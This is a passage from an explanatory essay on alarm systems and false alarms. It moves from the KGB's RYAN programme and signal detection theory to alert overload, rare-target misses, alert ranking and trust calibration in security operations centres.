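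Officers abroad supplied the observations. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, most officers at the KGB's London station had become increasingly sceptical of the programme by March 1984, but they forwarded whatever "evidence" they could find. One report, on a local campaign for blood donors, matched an indicator, and Moscow praised it as especially interesting. The station also cabled a British newspaper story about a cruise-missile exercise as a matter of strategic importance. When the station failed to send its fortnightly reports, Moscow sent reminders.

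An officer in London could therefore be praised for reporting a worthless sign and reprimanded for reporting nothing. If officers report a sign even when they think it means nothing, Moscow will receive about as many reports in peacetime as before a war, and the likelihood ratio of a report approaches 1. The reports also arrived without specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily discount the one that came from the newspaper. The KGB seems to have recognised part of the problem. According to Wolf's note, field units would receive a modified assignment instead of the indicator list, partly to prevent boilerplate reporting.

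Historians dispute how much RYAN mattered in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Board concluded that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an attack and that RYAN added to their anxiety. The conclusion of CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) is titled "The War Scare Was for Real". Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project at the time of the exercise. A month earlier, the head of KGB foreign intelligence had told the East Germans that the central decisions had yet to be made. Miles also points out that the evidence linking RYAN to the exercise comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain.

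*¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) likewise concludes from East German files that RYAN began in 1979 as a trial of computers in intelligence analysis and started to become operational only in 1984. The date of the 292 indicators is also uncertain. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* attributes them to a catalogue from 1984 or 1985, while Miles says the KGB settled the list only in 1986. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the Soviet leaders were both posturing and afraid.

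The East German files make it hard to believe that RYAN's computers sounded an alarm in 1983. Soviet commanders may still have been alarmed, and Colom Piella acknowledges unusual military movements during the exercise that nobody has satisfactorily explained. The stories about the London station date from after the exercise, so they don't depend on this dispute, although they probably come largely from Gordievsky. Wolf later called the system a "burdensome waste of time", and both sides of the dispute describe intelligence officers who had little faith in it.

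### Sensitivity and criterion

An alarm system can perform badly because its evidence is poor or because its threshold is badly set. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, distinguishes these two causes.

Suppose a system reduces its evidence each day to a single score. Quiet days produce a range of scores, and days with an event produce a range with a higher average, but the two ranges overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, both follow bell curves of the same width. The sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the score above which the system raises an alarm. If quiet days average 0, then

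> false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(criterion)
>
> miss rate = Φ(criterion − *d′*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Lowering the criterion reduces misses and increases false alarms. For a system with a *d′* of 3, the possible settings include these:

| Criterion | Events missed | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 1,000 quiet days |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.00 | 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
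| 2.16 | 20% | 1.5% | 15 |
| 1.36 | 5% | 9% | 88 |
| 0.67 | 1% | 25% | 250 |
| −0.09 | 0.1% | 54% | 536 |

Cutting misses from 5% to 1% raises the false-alarm rate from about 9% to 25%. If an event happens on one day in 1,000, this adds about 4,000 false alarms for each additional event caught. Cutting misses further, to 0.1%, requires the system to raise an alarm on more than half of all quiet days.

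A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible criterion. Changing the criterion moves the system along its curve, but getting a better curve takes better evidence, such as a new sensor or a more diagnostic indicator. With a *d′* of 4, the system could miss 5% of events with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. With a *d′* of 0, it would be as likely to raise an alarm on a quiet day as during an event, whatever the criterion. A supplier who announces fewer misses may have improved the detector or just lowered its criterion, and a buyer needs the false-alarm rate to know which.

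Finley's tornado forecasts had a *d′* of about 2.1. To catch 95% of tornadoes with the same skill, he would have had to issue about 930 false alarms instead of 72. The imaginary system with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate had a *d′* of 4.7, yet only 1% of its alarms were real when the event was rare. Moscow lowered the criterion in London by rewarding any report. Moscow also reduced sensitivity, because reports without sources gave analysts less to go on.

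Real scores don't always follow bell curves. A broken sensor can produce an extreme score on a quiet day, in which case raising the criterion removes fewer false alarms than the table shows. Estimating *d′* also requires a reasonable number of real events, which network defenders may have but strategic analysts usually don't. For strategic warning, the theory is mainly useful as a reminder that lowering the threshold increases false alarms.

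### When a probability is high enough to act on

The ROC curve lists the available trade-offs, and choosing among them requires costs. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, *C*<sub>FA</sub> the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of failing to act on a real one. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FA</sub>. Acting is cheaper when

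> (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FA</sub> < *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>

Adding *p* × *C*<sub>FA</sub> to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

> act when *p* > *C*<sub>FA</sub> ÷ (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>)

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Just above that threshold, acting is the right decision even though about 999 in 1,000 alarms will be false.

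*C*<sub>miss</sub> covers only the damage that acting would prevent. A city that expects a flood in ten minutes can't save its buildings, so *C*<sub>miss</sub> excludes their value. If a response would prevent only half the damage, *C*<sub>miss</sub> is half as large and the threshold nearly doubles.

Under the cost rule, the best criterion is to raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio of the score exceeds the odds against the event multiplied by *C*<sub>FA</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>miss</sub>. Take the system with a *d′* of 3, and suppose a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the event occurs on one day in 1,000, the required likelihood ratio is about 1. The best criterion is then halfway between the average scores with and without the event, where the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 6.7%. If a crisis raises the chance to one day in 100, the best criterion misses only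 1.2% of events but has a false-alarm rate of 23%. The probability that justifies action is still 0.1%, but a lower score is enough to reach it. A fixed criterion will therefore be too sensitive in calm periods or not sensitive enough in a crisis.

### Different thresholds for different responses

Commanders seldom face a single decision about whether to act. They can look again, take a precaution, mobilise or strike, and each option has different costs. The next table gives these costs in arbitrary units.

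| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Loss prevented if it is real | Act above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Check another source** | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| **Quietly disperse some aircraft** | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| **Mobilise publicly** | 2,000 | 10,000 | 17% |
| **Launch a nuclear strike** | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99% |

A 1% chance of attack justifies only the first two responses in the table, which compares each response with doing nothing. To choose between two responses, the commander should compare the extra cost of the stronger one with the extra loss it would prevent.

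The exact numbers are debatable, but no reasonable change would justify a strike at 1%. A nuclear war started by mistake would have to do only about a hundredth of the harm the strike would prevent. A strike can't undo an attack already under way, and nobody can recall the missiles if the alarm proves false. American missile warning already used separate thresholds in 1979, when an ambiguous signal was enough for duty officers to confer but not to bring in the President.

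Grabo applied similar reasoning to Pearl Harbor. She thought that an estimate in early December 1941 of even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet. By the cost rule, dispersing is the right decision if its benefit in an attack is more than nine times the harm of dispersing needlessly. She also warned against treating every situation as the worst case, because analysts who did so would soon lose all credibility. Analysts can set a low threshold for reporting a possibility and still say honestly that it is unlikely.

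Mobilisation has a high threshold partly because the other side can see it. Grabo noted that a large mobilisation or combat alert might deter an enemy who had not yet decided to attack, but might also provoke a strike that would not otherwise have come. The risk of provoking a strike is part of the harm of a false alarm, though hidden precautions avoid much of it.

During the Able Archer 83 exercise, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces Europe, learned that Soviet air forces had gone on heightened alert. He advised against raising American readiness in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called this advice fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told the officers running the exercise what the Soviet alert might mean. The board recommended that analysts give leaders several explanations of an opponent's behaviour, with a rough probability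 for each and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly.

By the Board's reasoning, dismissing real Soviet fear might have made war more likely, for example by leading to a provocative exercise, while mistaking propaganda for real fear probably would not have. Restraint could therefore be the better choice even if propaganda was the more likely explanation. This holds even if Miles is right that Soviet leaders never expected an attack, because American officials couldn't have been sure of that in 1983.

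### Who sets the threshold

Under the cost rule, analysts are best placed to estimate the probability. Whoever is responsible for the consequences, such as a government, a military commander or a company's management, should estimate the costs. A software supplier doesn't know what an hour of downtime costs a particular hospital, yet any default threshold implies an estimate of that cost. Users can't see that estimate when the system reports only "alarm" or "no alarm". A probability, or an alarm with several levels, leaves more of the choice to them.

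Decision-makers can't read every estimate, so they have to choose in advance which ones they want to see. A minister might ask to see any judgment that puts the chance of invasion above 2%. Without such an instruction, analysts have to guess how much ministers fear a surprise and how much they dislike being interrupted.

Blame also distorts the choice of threshold. Suppose a miss does an organisation 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the event occurs on one day in 1,000. With a *d′* of 3, the threshold that minimises expected harm produces about 12 false alarms per 1,000 quiet days and misses 23% of events. A designer who would take the full blame for a miss but feels only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm would sensibly prefer a threshold that produces 67 false alarms per 1,000 quiet days and misses 6.7% of events. Most of the harm from those false alarms would fall on the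 people who answer them.

The same incentive makes indicator lists longer. Miles reports that when Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's secret police, saw a catalogue of RYAN criteria in 1983, he complained that it was still too narrow. After a disaster, investigators can usually find a sign that was missing from the list or that someone ignored, but they rarely examine the thousands of hours people spent on signs that meant nothing.

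Analysts who must sign a judgment can face the opposite pressure. Grabo described their reluctance to draw firm conclusions from incomplete evidence, or to change conclusions they had already put in print. The Board observed that the safest prediction is always that tomorrow will resemble today, and it criticised two 1984 estimates for confidently dismissing Soviet fears. So blame is likely to produce too many alarms where raising one is anonymous and easy, and too few where a named person has to persuade a minister. Rewarding people for warnings, as Moscow did, is a poor remedy for having too few. Managers would do better to record the probabilities analysts give, including for events that don't happen, and judge them on the whole record.

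A false alarm also does more harm when there are many others. A 15-minute check matters little when an analyst has nothing else to do, but when the queue is full, it may keep the analyst from investigating a real attack further down. A threshold that is reasonable for each alert considered alone can therefore be far too low for all of them together.

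## Working through more alerts than anyone can check

Suppose a SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day, three of which come from real attacks. Ten analysts who each work eight hours and spend ten minutes on an alert can check 480 alerts, or 16% of the total. If they choose alerts at random, never tire and recognise every attack they look at, they will find an average of about 0.5 attacks a day, and on 59% of days they will find none.

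The SOC would need 56 analysts to find 2.7 of the three attacks by checking alerts at random. Ten analysts could instead open all 3,000 alerts by spending 96 seconds on each. Even if they caught only half of the real attacks this way, they would find 1.5 a day, three times as many as by checking a random sample carefully. An analyst who skims is therefore not necessarily careless or exhausted. The team would do better still with software that ranks the alerts. If 90% of the real ones are in the top 300, the same ten analysts can check those carefully in a combined 50 hours and find 2.7 attacks.

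People use "alert fatigue" to mean this shortage of time, but also three psychological problems: analysts learn from false alerts to disbelieve later ones, their attention declines over a long watch, and they tend to miss things because they are rare. A shorter shift may help a tired analyst, but it doesn't reduce a queue six times longer than the team can handle.

### Where the volume figures come from

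Some real queues are much worse than this one. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, a router that automatically blocks suspicious addresses dealt with 45% of the alerts between late 2020 and mid-2022. That still left about 13,764 a day for a nine-person team. At ten minutes per alert, the team could check 432 a day, or 3%.

The centre's records also suggest that staffing affects how soon analysts notice an attack. More of the successful attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most of the attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. In the November 2021 break-in, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. Fewer people work at night, and those who do may also be less alert. Either could explain the delays, and the timings can't separate the two.

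Yang and colleagues counted alerts in logs, but many of the figures in news stories come from polls by companies that sell security software. Security Magazine reported on one such poll, Orca Security's *2022 Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report*, in which 79% of respondents said they had more than 500 cloud alerts open each day, and 62% said that alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. Open alerts are a backlog, however, so 500 of them could have arrived in one day or over a month. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* covers a poll of hundreds of security professionals by the threat-detection company Vectra. Respondents complained that false positives from their suppliers' tools were burning them out and letting real threats through.

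Such polls are reasonable evidence that many analysts feel overwhelmed, but poor evidence of how many alerts a typical SOC receives, because respondents estimate their own volumes and the sponsor benefits from a large number. Academic papers that cite industry reports for alert volumes, such as *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, have the same problem.

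### What "99% false positives" means

Estimates of how many alerts are false vary even more. Security Magazine's headline on the Orca poll put the share at one-fifth. Another common figure, 99%, goes back at least to work by Klaus Julisch in 2003. It reappears in the title of a well-known study, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, mostly in Britain. That 99% is one lead analyst's estimate, and he added that "we still have to look at them". In the survey, one respondent said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

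Much of the disagreement is about which alarms count as false. An analyst at another SOC told the interviewers that most alarms were benign triggers, correct matches on legitimate activity. For example, outdated versions of Java set off many accurate alerts at companies that have knowingly kept the old software. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% figure counted mostly benign triggers and did not measure how badly the tools performed.

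This distinction may explain an odd result from earlier interviews. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a major problem, though managers and analysts disagreed about much else. Staff who use "false positive" only for alerts caused by a broken rule can honestly say they see few, even if they spend most of the day on alerts that reveal no threat.

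Some alerts are hard to classify either way. A customer of one SOC in the study sold a product with "drop table" in its name, apparently a folding side table. That is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The rule also caught real attacks, so the SOC couldn't switch it off.

Analysts also work under conflicting incentives. Some SOCs judge them by how many cases they close, which rewards dismissing alerts quickly. At companies that monitor other firms' networks under contract, interviewees described escalating almost anything suspicious because they feared fines or looking incompetent.

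### Learned disbelief

In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of Target, an American retailer, to steal customers' card details. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a new detection system caught the malware, and Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to its counterpart in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues say only that the alarm might have met with scepticism. The usual explanation, that earlier false alarms had taught the Minneapolis team to doubt the system, is plausible, but a busy team that believed the alarm could also have failed to act on it.

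To tell disbelief from overload, researchers need to give people enough time to respond and see whether they still dismiss alarms. In laboratory experiments that did this, people tended to act on alarms about as often as they believed the system to be right. In SOCs, the evidence comes mainly from interviews. One analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues said he couldn't have much respect for a system that did not show why it had raised an alert. Several interviewees trusted alarms that combined evidence from different sources, especially when they had written the rules themselves. So disbelief can depend on whether analysts can check an alarm, as well as on how many false alarms they have seen.

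### Declining attention

Research on long watches began with radar operators in the Second World War. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

The finding applies best to people who watch live screens, such as radar operators and guards monitoring cameras. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, vigilance experiments use signals that appear only briefly, whereas an X-ray image stays up until the viewer moves on. Most security alerts also stay in the queue, so an analyst won't miss one by looking away for a second, though a tired analyst may still judge it badly.

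Carnegie Mellon University describes an experiment closer to live monitoring, in which people watched simulated security-camera video for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when there were 2 and about 25% when there were 25. Many of the missed threats were obvious, such as someone brandishing a knife. Both groups watched for the same length of time, so the difference reflects how often threats appeared.

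Nobody seems to have measured a comparable decline over a SOC shift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines a suitable measure, the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift, but the evidence it cites comes from interviews and practitioners' reports. Researchers could easily test for a decline by giving analysts the same labelled alerts at different hours of a shift.

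### Missing rare targets

People can also miss a target that stays in plain view because targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search images somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, false alarms usually fall along with hits when targets become rare. One explanation, from signal detection theory, is that people have raised their criterion for reporting a target. They also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there.

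Raising the criterion can be rational. To make the fewest total errors, someone with a *d′* of 3 would have to miss 6.7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 51% when only 1 in 100 did. That would be the best policy if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, and by that standard Wolfe's volunteers adjusted too little. But a missed bomb is far worse than a needless bag search, and people whose criterion rises simply because bombs are rare ignore that difference.

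In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong key by accident. Their 20 participants looked for tools among other objects, pressing one key for "present" and another for "absent". Half of them could press a third key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of images with a target | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
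|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People had often noticed the tool just after pressing "absent". This is a reason to let analysts easily reopen a network alert they have just closed. But participants answered in under three seconds on average, so they had far more opportunity for slips than an analyst who spends ten minutes on an alert. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explained radiologists' errors, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

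Later work suggests that slips are only part of the problem. In a 2013 study by Wolfe and others, newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected more of them in that set and were still doing better in the fifth, though practice may account for some of the later improvement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites this and other research as evidence that trained screeners and radiologists also miss more targets when targets are rare.

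People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. The game had 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise, and players had less chance to learn them. A SOC analyst faces the same difficulty with an attack technique that appears once a year, even if other attacks are common.

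The effect has proved hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of images with many targets and telling people whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did no better than having a second person screen each image. A SOC that plants simulated attacks in the queue should therefore tell analysts whether they caught them, and compare the benefit with that of having a second analyst check each alert.

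Feedback may also matter because an analyst who hasn't seen an attack for weeks might either dismiss too much or start to find ordinary activity suspicious. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the usual low-prevalence effect with an opposite one, in which people begin to count more things as targets once real ones become rare.

### An experiment with false alerts

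Few researchers have tested directly whether a high share of false alerts makes people worse at network monitoring. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested this with 52 volunteers at an American university, mostly students, and analysed the results of 51. Each participant decided whether to escalate or dismiss 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which a user logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins. A guide explained the innocent causes, such as a private network that disguises the user's location, but nobody told participants whether their decisions were right.

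One group saw 25 real and 25 false alerts, while the other saw 7 real and 43 false ones (86% false). The percentages below are medians.

| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Real alerts escalated** | 83% | 86% |
| **Escalated alerts that were real (precision)** | 80% | 33% |
| **Time for the whole task** | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The paper reports that precision was 47% lower, meaning 47 percentage points, and that people worked 40% slower. Both differences were statistically significant, but sensitivity, the share of real alerts that people escalated, did not differ significantly.

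The fall in precision could come from arithmetic alone, even if false alerts don't impair judgment. Suppose both groups escalate 80% of real alerts and 20% of false ones. The first group would escalate 20 real and 5 false alerts, a precision of 80%. The second group, which saw more false alerts, would escalate 5.6 real and 8.6 false ones on average, a precision of 39%.

The paper's averages support this reading. Overall accuracy was 75% in the first group and 76% in the second. Together with the average sensitivity, this implies that people wrongly accepted about 28% of false alerts in the first group and 23% in the second. The second group, which saw more false alerts, was if anything slightly better at dismissing them.

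The extra time could also come partly from the mix of alerts. If people spent about 8 seconds on a real alert and 24 on a false one, the two groups' average times would match the results without anyone having slowed down. The paper doesn't compare the times for real and false alerts. Its authors also suggest that people who saw few real alerts may have taken longer to learn what one looked like.

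The sensitivity result doesn't show that false alerts are harmless either. Average sensitivity was 78% in the first group and 69% in the second, though the medians were nearly equal. Each person saw only seven real alerts, so each miss lowered a participant's score by 14 points, and the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect. The paper also describes an earlier experiment on malicious email, by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock, in which detection suffered only when 99% of the messages were harmless. That proportion is closer to conditions in many SOCs.

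The experiment provides little evidence about alert fatigue, because the task took less than 20 minutes on average and the groups rated their workload and frustration similarly. But it does show that a SOC can't conclude from low precision alone that its analysts are tired or careless. To do that, the SOC would have to track how often they accept false alerts and miss real ones, using alerts it already knows to be real or false.

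### Ranking alerts by risk

Software can assess an alert partly by what else happened around the same time. A PDF reader that crashes, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day may mean that malware is stealing data. Risk-based alerting, which practitioners have promoted since 2018, adds up such signs for each computer or user and notifies an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. Companies have reported large benefits, including an 80% reduction in alerts at one company, but nobody tested the method systematically until Uetz and colleagues in 2026.

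They used it to rank alerts rather than discard them, and tested five assumptions about real attacks: that they set off severe alerts, many alerts close together, many different kinds of alert, unusual kinds, and alerts at irregular times. For each of their eight datasets, they combined the five scores using weights chosen from the other seven, so they never tested a ranking on the data used to set its weights. On average, a randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% when they ranked alerts by severity alone.

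In the two datasets with the smallest share of real alerts, the top tenth of the queue contained these numbers of real alerts:

| Dataset | Real alerts in total | In the top tenth, ranked by risk | In the top tenth, ranked by severity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Small company network** | 44 | 43 | 28.6 |
| **Larger corporate network** | 51 | 50 | 7.7 |

In the larger network, a random order would have put about 5 real alerts in the top tenth, so ranking by severity was hardly better than chance. Many SOCs probably rank by severity anyway, because detection rules usually come with a severity level.

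The number of different kinds of alert was the best single clue to an attack. Unusual kinds of alert did no better than chance across the eight datasets, which is surprising because Yang and colleagues suggest using rare or abnormal patterns to pick out attacks. One reason may be that a noisy attack can trigger so many alerts of the same kind that they are no longer rare.

Both networks in the table were simulations with artificial users, as were most of the others in the test. Each contained a single attack, carried out in several steps. An analyst who opened a few of the 43 alerts might have discovered the whole attack, so even the severity ranking could have been good enough on the smaller network. An attack that sets off only one alert is a bigger worry, because the two strongest clues both depend on other alerts nearby and so wouldn't help to find it. An attacker who knows this could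 spread the steps over several days.

Another limitation is that the best ranking required a wait of about half an hour, because it used alerts from after each event as well as before it. Using only earlier alerts reduced the 92% to 75%. Uetz and colleagues also did not test the ranking with analysts, and they acknowledge that people who distrust it may keep checking low-priority alerts.

Ranking doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect either. In the queue of 3,000, it raises the share of opened alerts that are real from 0.1% to 0.9%, which is still about the prevalence at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets. If analysts missed the same share, they would find 1.9 attacks a day instead of 2.7. A ten-minute investigation is very different from a glance at an image, so the true loss may be much smaller, though not necessarily zero.

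### What each remedy may hide

Tariq and colleagues' 2025 survey sorts remedies into automation, tools that help analysts understand alerts, and systems that learn from analysts as they work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) covers 119 publications and is organized by stage of the work, from filtering and ranking to grouping and written assistance. It found many good benchmark results but few studies from working SOCs. Each remedy can also hide something an analyst needed to see.

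| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuning detection rules** | Lack of time, disbelief | Attacks that resemble the activity a rule now ignores |
| **Grouping related alerts** | Lack of time | Details of single alerts, such as which machines an attacker reached |
| **Closing or blocking automatically** | Lack of time | Attacks that look routine, and legitimate work that the system blocks |
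| **Rotating analysts** | Declining attention | Slow attacks whose signs reach different people |
| **Ranking** | Lack of time | Attacks too far down for anyone to open |

Tuning changes the rules that produce bad alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) favours designing more specific detection rules over "end of pipe" software that tries to filter a large volume of alerts after they are raised. A well-tuned rule also gives analysts less reason to distrust the next alert. But when tuning stops a rule from firing, analysts may have no alert to review. If a SOC exempts its own vulnerability scanner from a rule, the exemption also covers an intruder who takes over the scanner. Each exemption should therefore be narrow, and someone should review it when the network changes.

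Grouping alerts can lose their details. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring tool combined many scans by one attacker into a single alert without listing the targets. Yang and colleagues could identify a victim for only about half of the alerts. Matching the alerts with separate connection records raised the number of known victim addresses from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre deletes those records after two years, so a later investigation could not have recovered the addresses this way. A group should keep links to every alert inside it. Some systems also let an analyst judge a whole group at once. DeepCASE, one such system, reportedly cut analysts' workload by 90%, but a single wrong judgment about a group can dismiss many alerts.

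Closing alerts automatically saves time but can discard real alerts. According to the 2026 survey, filters in working SOCs typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of malicious alerts. With three real alerts a day, a filter at that limit would discard one about every 17 days. Automatic blocking can also interrupt legitimate work. At the supercomputing centre, about four in ten of the alerts that the router handled had a legitimate explanation, such as scans by outside security companies. Target's security staff had switched off automatic malware deletion, and Alahmadi and colleagues say that most SOCs avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business. A cautious SOC might close alerts automatically only when it can easily reverse the decision, and keep the closed alerts searchable.

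Rotation is the only one of the five that directly addresses tiredness. American airport screeners, for instance, have worked at the X-ray machine for 30 minutes at a time before moving to other duties. But rotation adds no capacity, and each handover can lose information. In a laboratory study by Noam Ben-Asher and Cleotilde Gonzalez, knowledge of the particular network improved people's decisions more than general security expertise did. If attackers steal a password on Monday and use it on Thursday, someone who worked on both days is more likely to connect the two events. For the same reason, Grabo preferred analysts who had followed a problem for months.

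Ranking leaves some attacks unread, but it deletes nothing, so a SOC can measure what it misses. In the queue of 3,000, checking the top 300 alerts takes 50 of the team's 80 hours, which leaves time for 180 more. Checking the next 180 in order might find more attacks in the short run. Choosing 180 at random from the remaining 2,700 would find only about one attack every 50 days, or seven a year, but the SOC could use those seven to estimate roughly how many attacks are ranked too low to be read, and to correct the ranking.

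## Adjusting trust to the system's record of errors

A SOC that checks a random sample of its low-ranked alerts builds a record of how often its software is wrong. Analysts' trust may not match that record, because it also depends on what colleagues think of the system, what its designers built it to do, and how badly it failed last time. Most research on how well trust matches performance comes from laboratories, where events are common and feedback is quick, unlike in strategic warning.

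### What trust rests on

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. This attitude may not match what analysts do. They may trust a tool but have no time to open it, or distrust it and follow it anyway because they trust their own judgment even less.

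Trust can rest on a system's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works and whether that method suits the situation) or its purpose (what its designers intended it for). A missile-warning officer might trust a satellite because it detected the last hundred launches, because a burning rocket motor is hard to hide from a heat sensor, or because engineers built it for this job. A new system has no record, so trust in it often starts from its purpose. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who read a description of an automatic controller's purpose trusted it highly on that basis from the start.

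Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Someone who treats nearly every alarm as real when only 30% are trusts the system too much, and someone who dismisses them all trusts it too little. Trust can also be right on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose a radar's alarms are real 60% of the time in calm weather and 5% of the time in storms, with equal numbers of alarms in each. An operator who expects 35% in calm weather and 30% in storms has the correct average, but trusts the alarms far too little in calm weather and far too much in storms. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in the system's capability produce only small changes in trust.

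Trust can also be too general. Suppose one of a detector's rules produced 100 alerts, half of them real, and another produced 900, all false. The detector's overall precision is 5%, but the first rule's is 50% and the second's is zero. An analyst needs a separate record for each rule, and a new record when conditions change. Without a new record, the analyst may still distrust a sensor a month after engineers repaired it, or keep trusting one that has broken.

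### How trust changes with experience

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated factories, where people could run a pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. When the controller developed a fault, trust fell over a period of time rather than all at once, and it recovered gradually after the fault ended. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

> rate of change of trust = (performance − trust) ÷ τ

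where trust and performance are on the same scale and τ is a time constant. If τ is 20 alarms, trust closes 63% of the gap after 20 alarms and 95% after 60. Lee and See report that a time-series model of this general kind accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in how people used the automation.

Unlike the equation, people don't treat good and bad surprises alike. Lee and See found that trust tends to reflect a system's worst behaviour, and that people continue to trust a system less if it started out unreliable, even after it improves. A small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one, probably because people can learn to work around a constant fault. In a simulation of a farm vehicle with a collision-warning system, *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* found that people judged the system less reliable, and trusted it less,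 when its errors were more recent. Last week's false alarms can therefore affect trust more than the year of good performance before them.

Distrust can prevent people from collecting the evidence that would correct it. An analyst who closes all of a rule's alerts without reading them will never learn that the rule has improved. Excessive trust can last too, because people check a trusted system less often and so notice fewer of its errors.

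People also rely partly on a system's reputation, which is not always accurate. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses, but a rumour that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. Choosing naturally suspicious people as analysts may not help. In another experiment they cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for low scorers.

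### Do false alarms damage only compliance?

Joachim Meyer proposed that compliance with a system's alarms and reliance on its silence might reflect separate kinds of trust. In principle, compliance should depend on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and reliance should depend on the share of silences that are correct. False alarms reduce precision but hardly affect how reliable silence is, while misses make silence less reliable.

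In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students used a warning indicator in a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production process. He varied the indicator's validity and how close it was to the information they were judging. The students only partly adjusted to its validity and kept responding to invalid warnings until the end. Invalid warnings were hardest to ignore when the indicator was part of the display they were judging. The results suggested that compliance and reliance might be distinct, but did not settle whether each is affected by only one kind of error.

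Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006). Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems with an automated aid. False alarms mainly hurt the monitoring task because people became less willing to respond, while misses mainly hurt the other tasks because people spent more time watching the gauges themselves. This was roughly what Meyer's distinction predicted.

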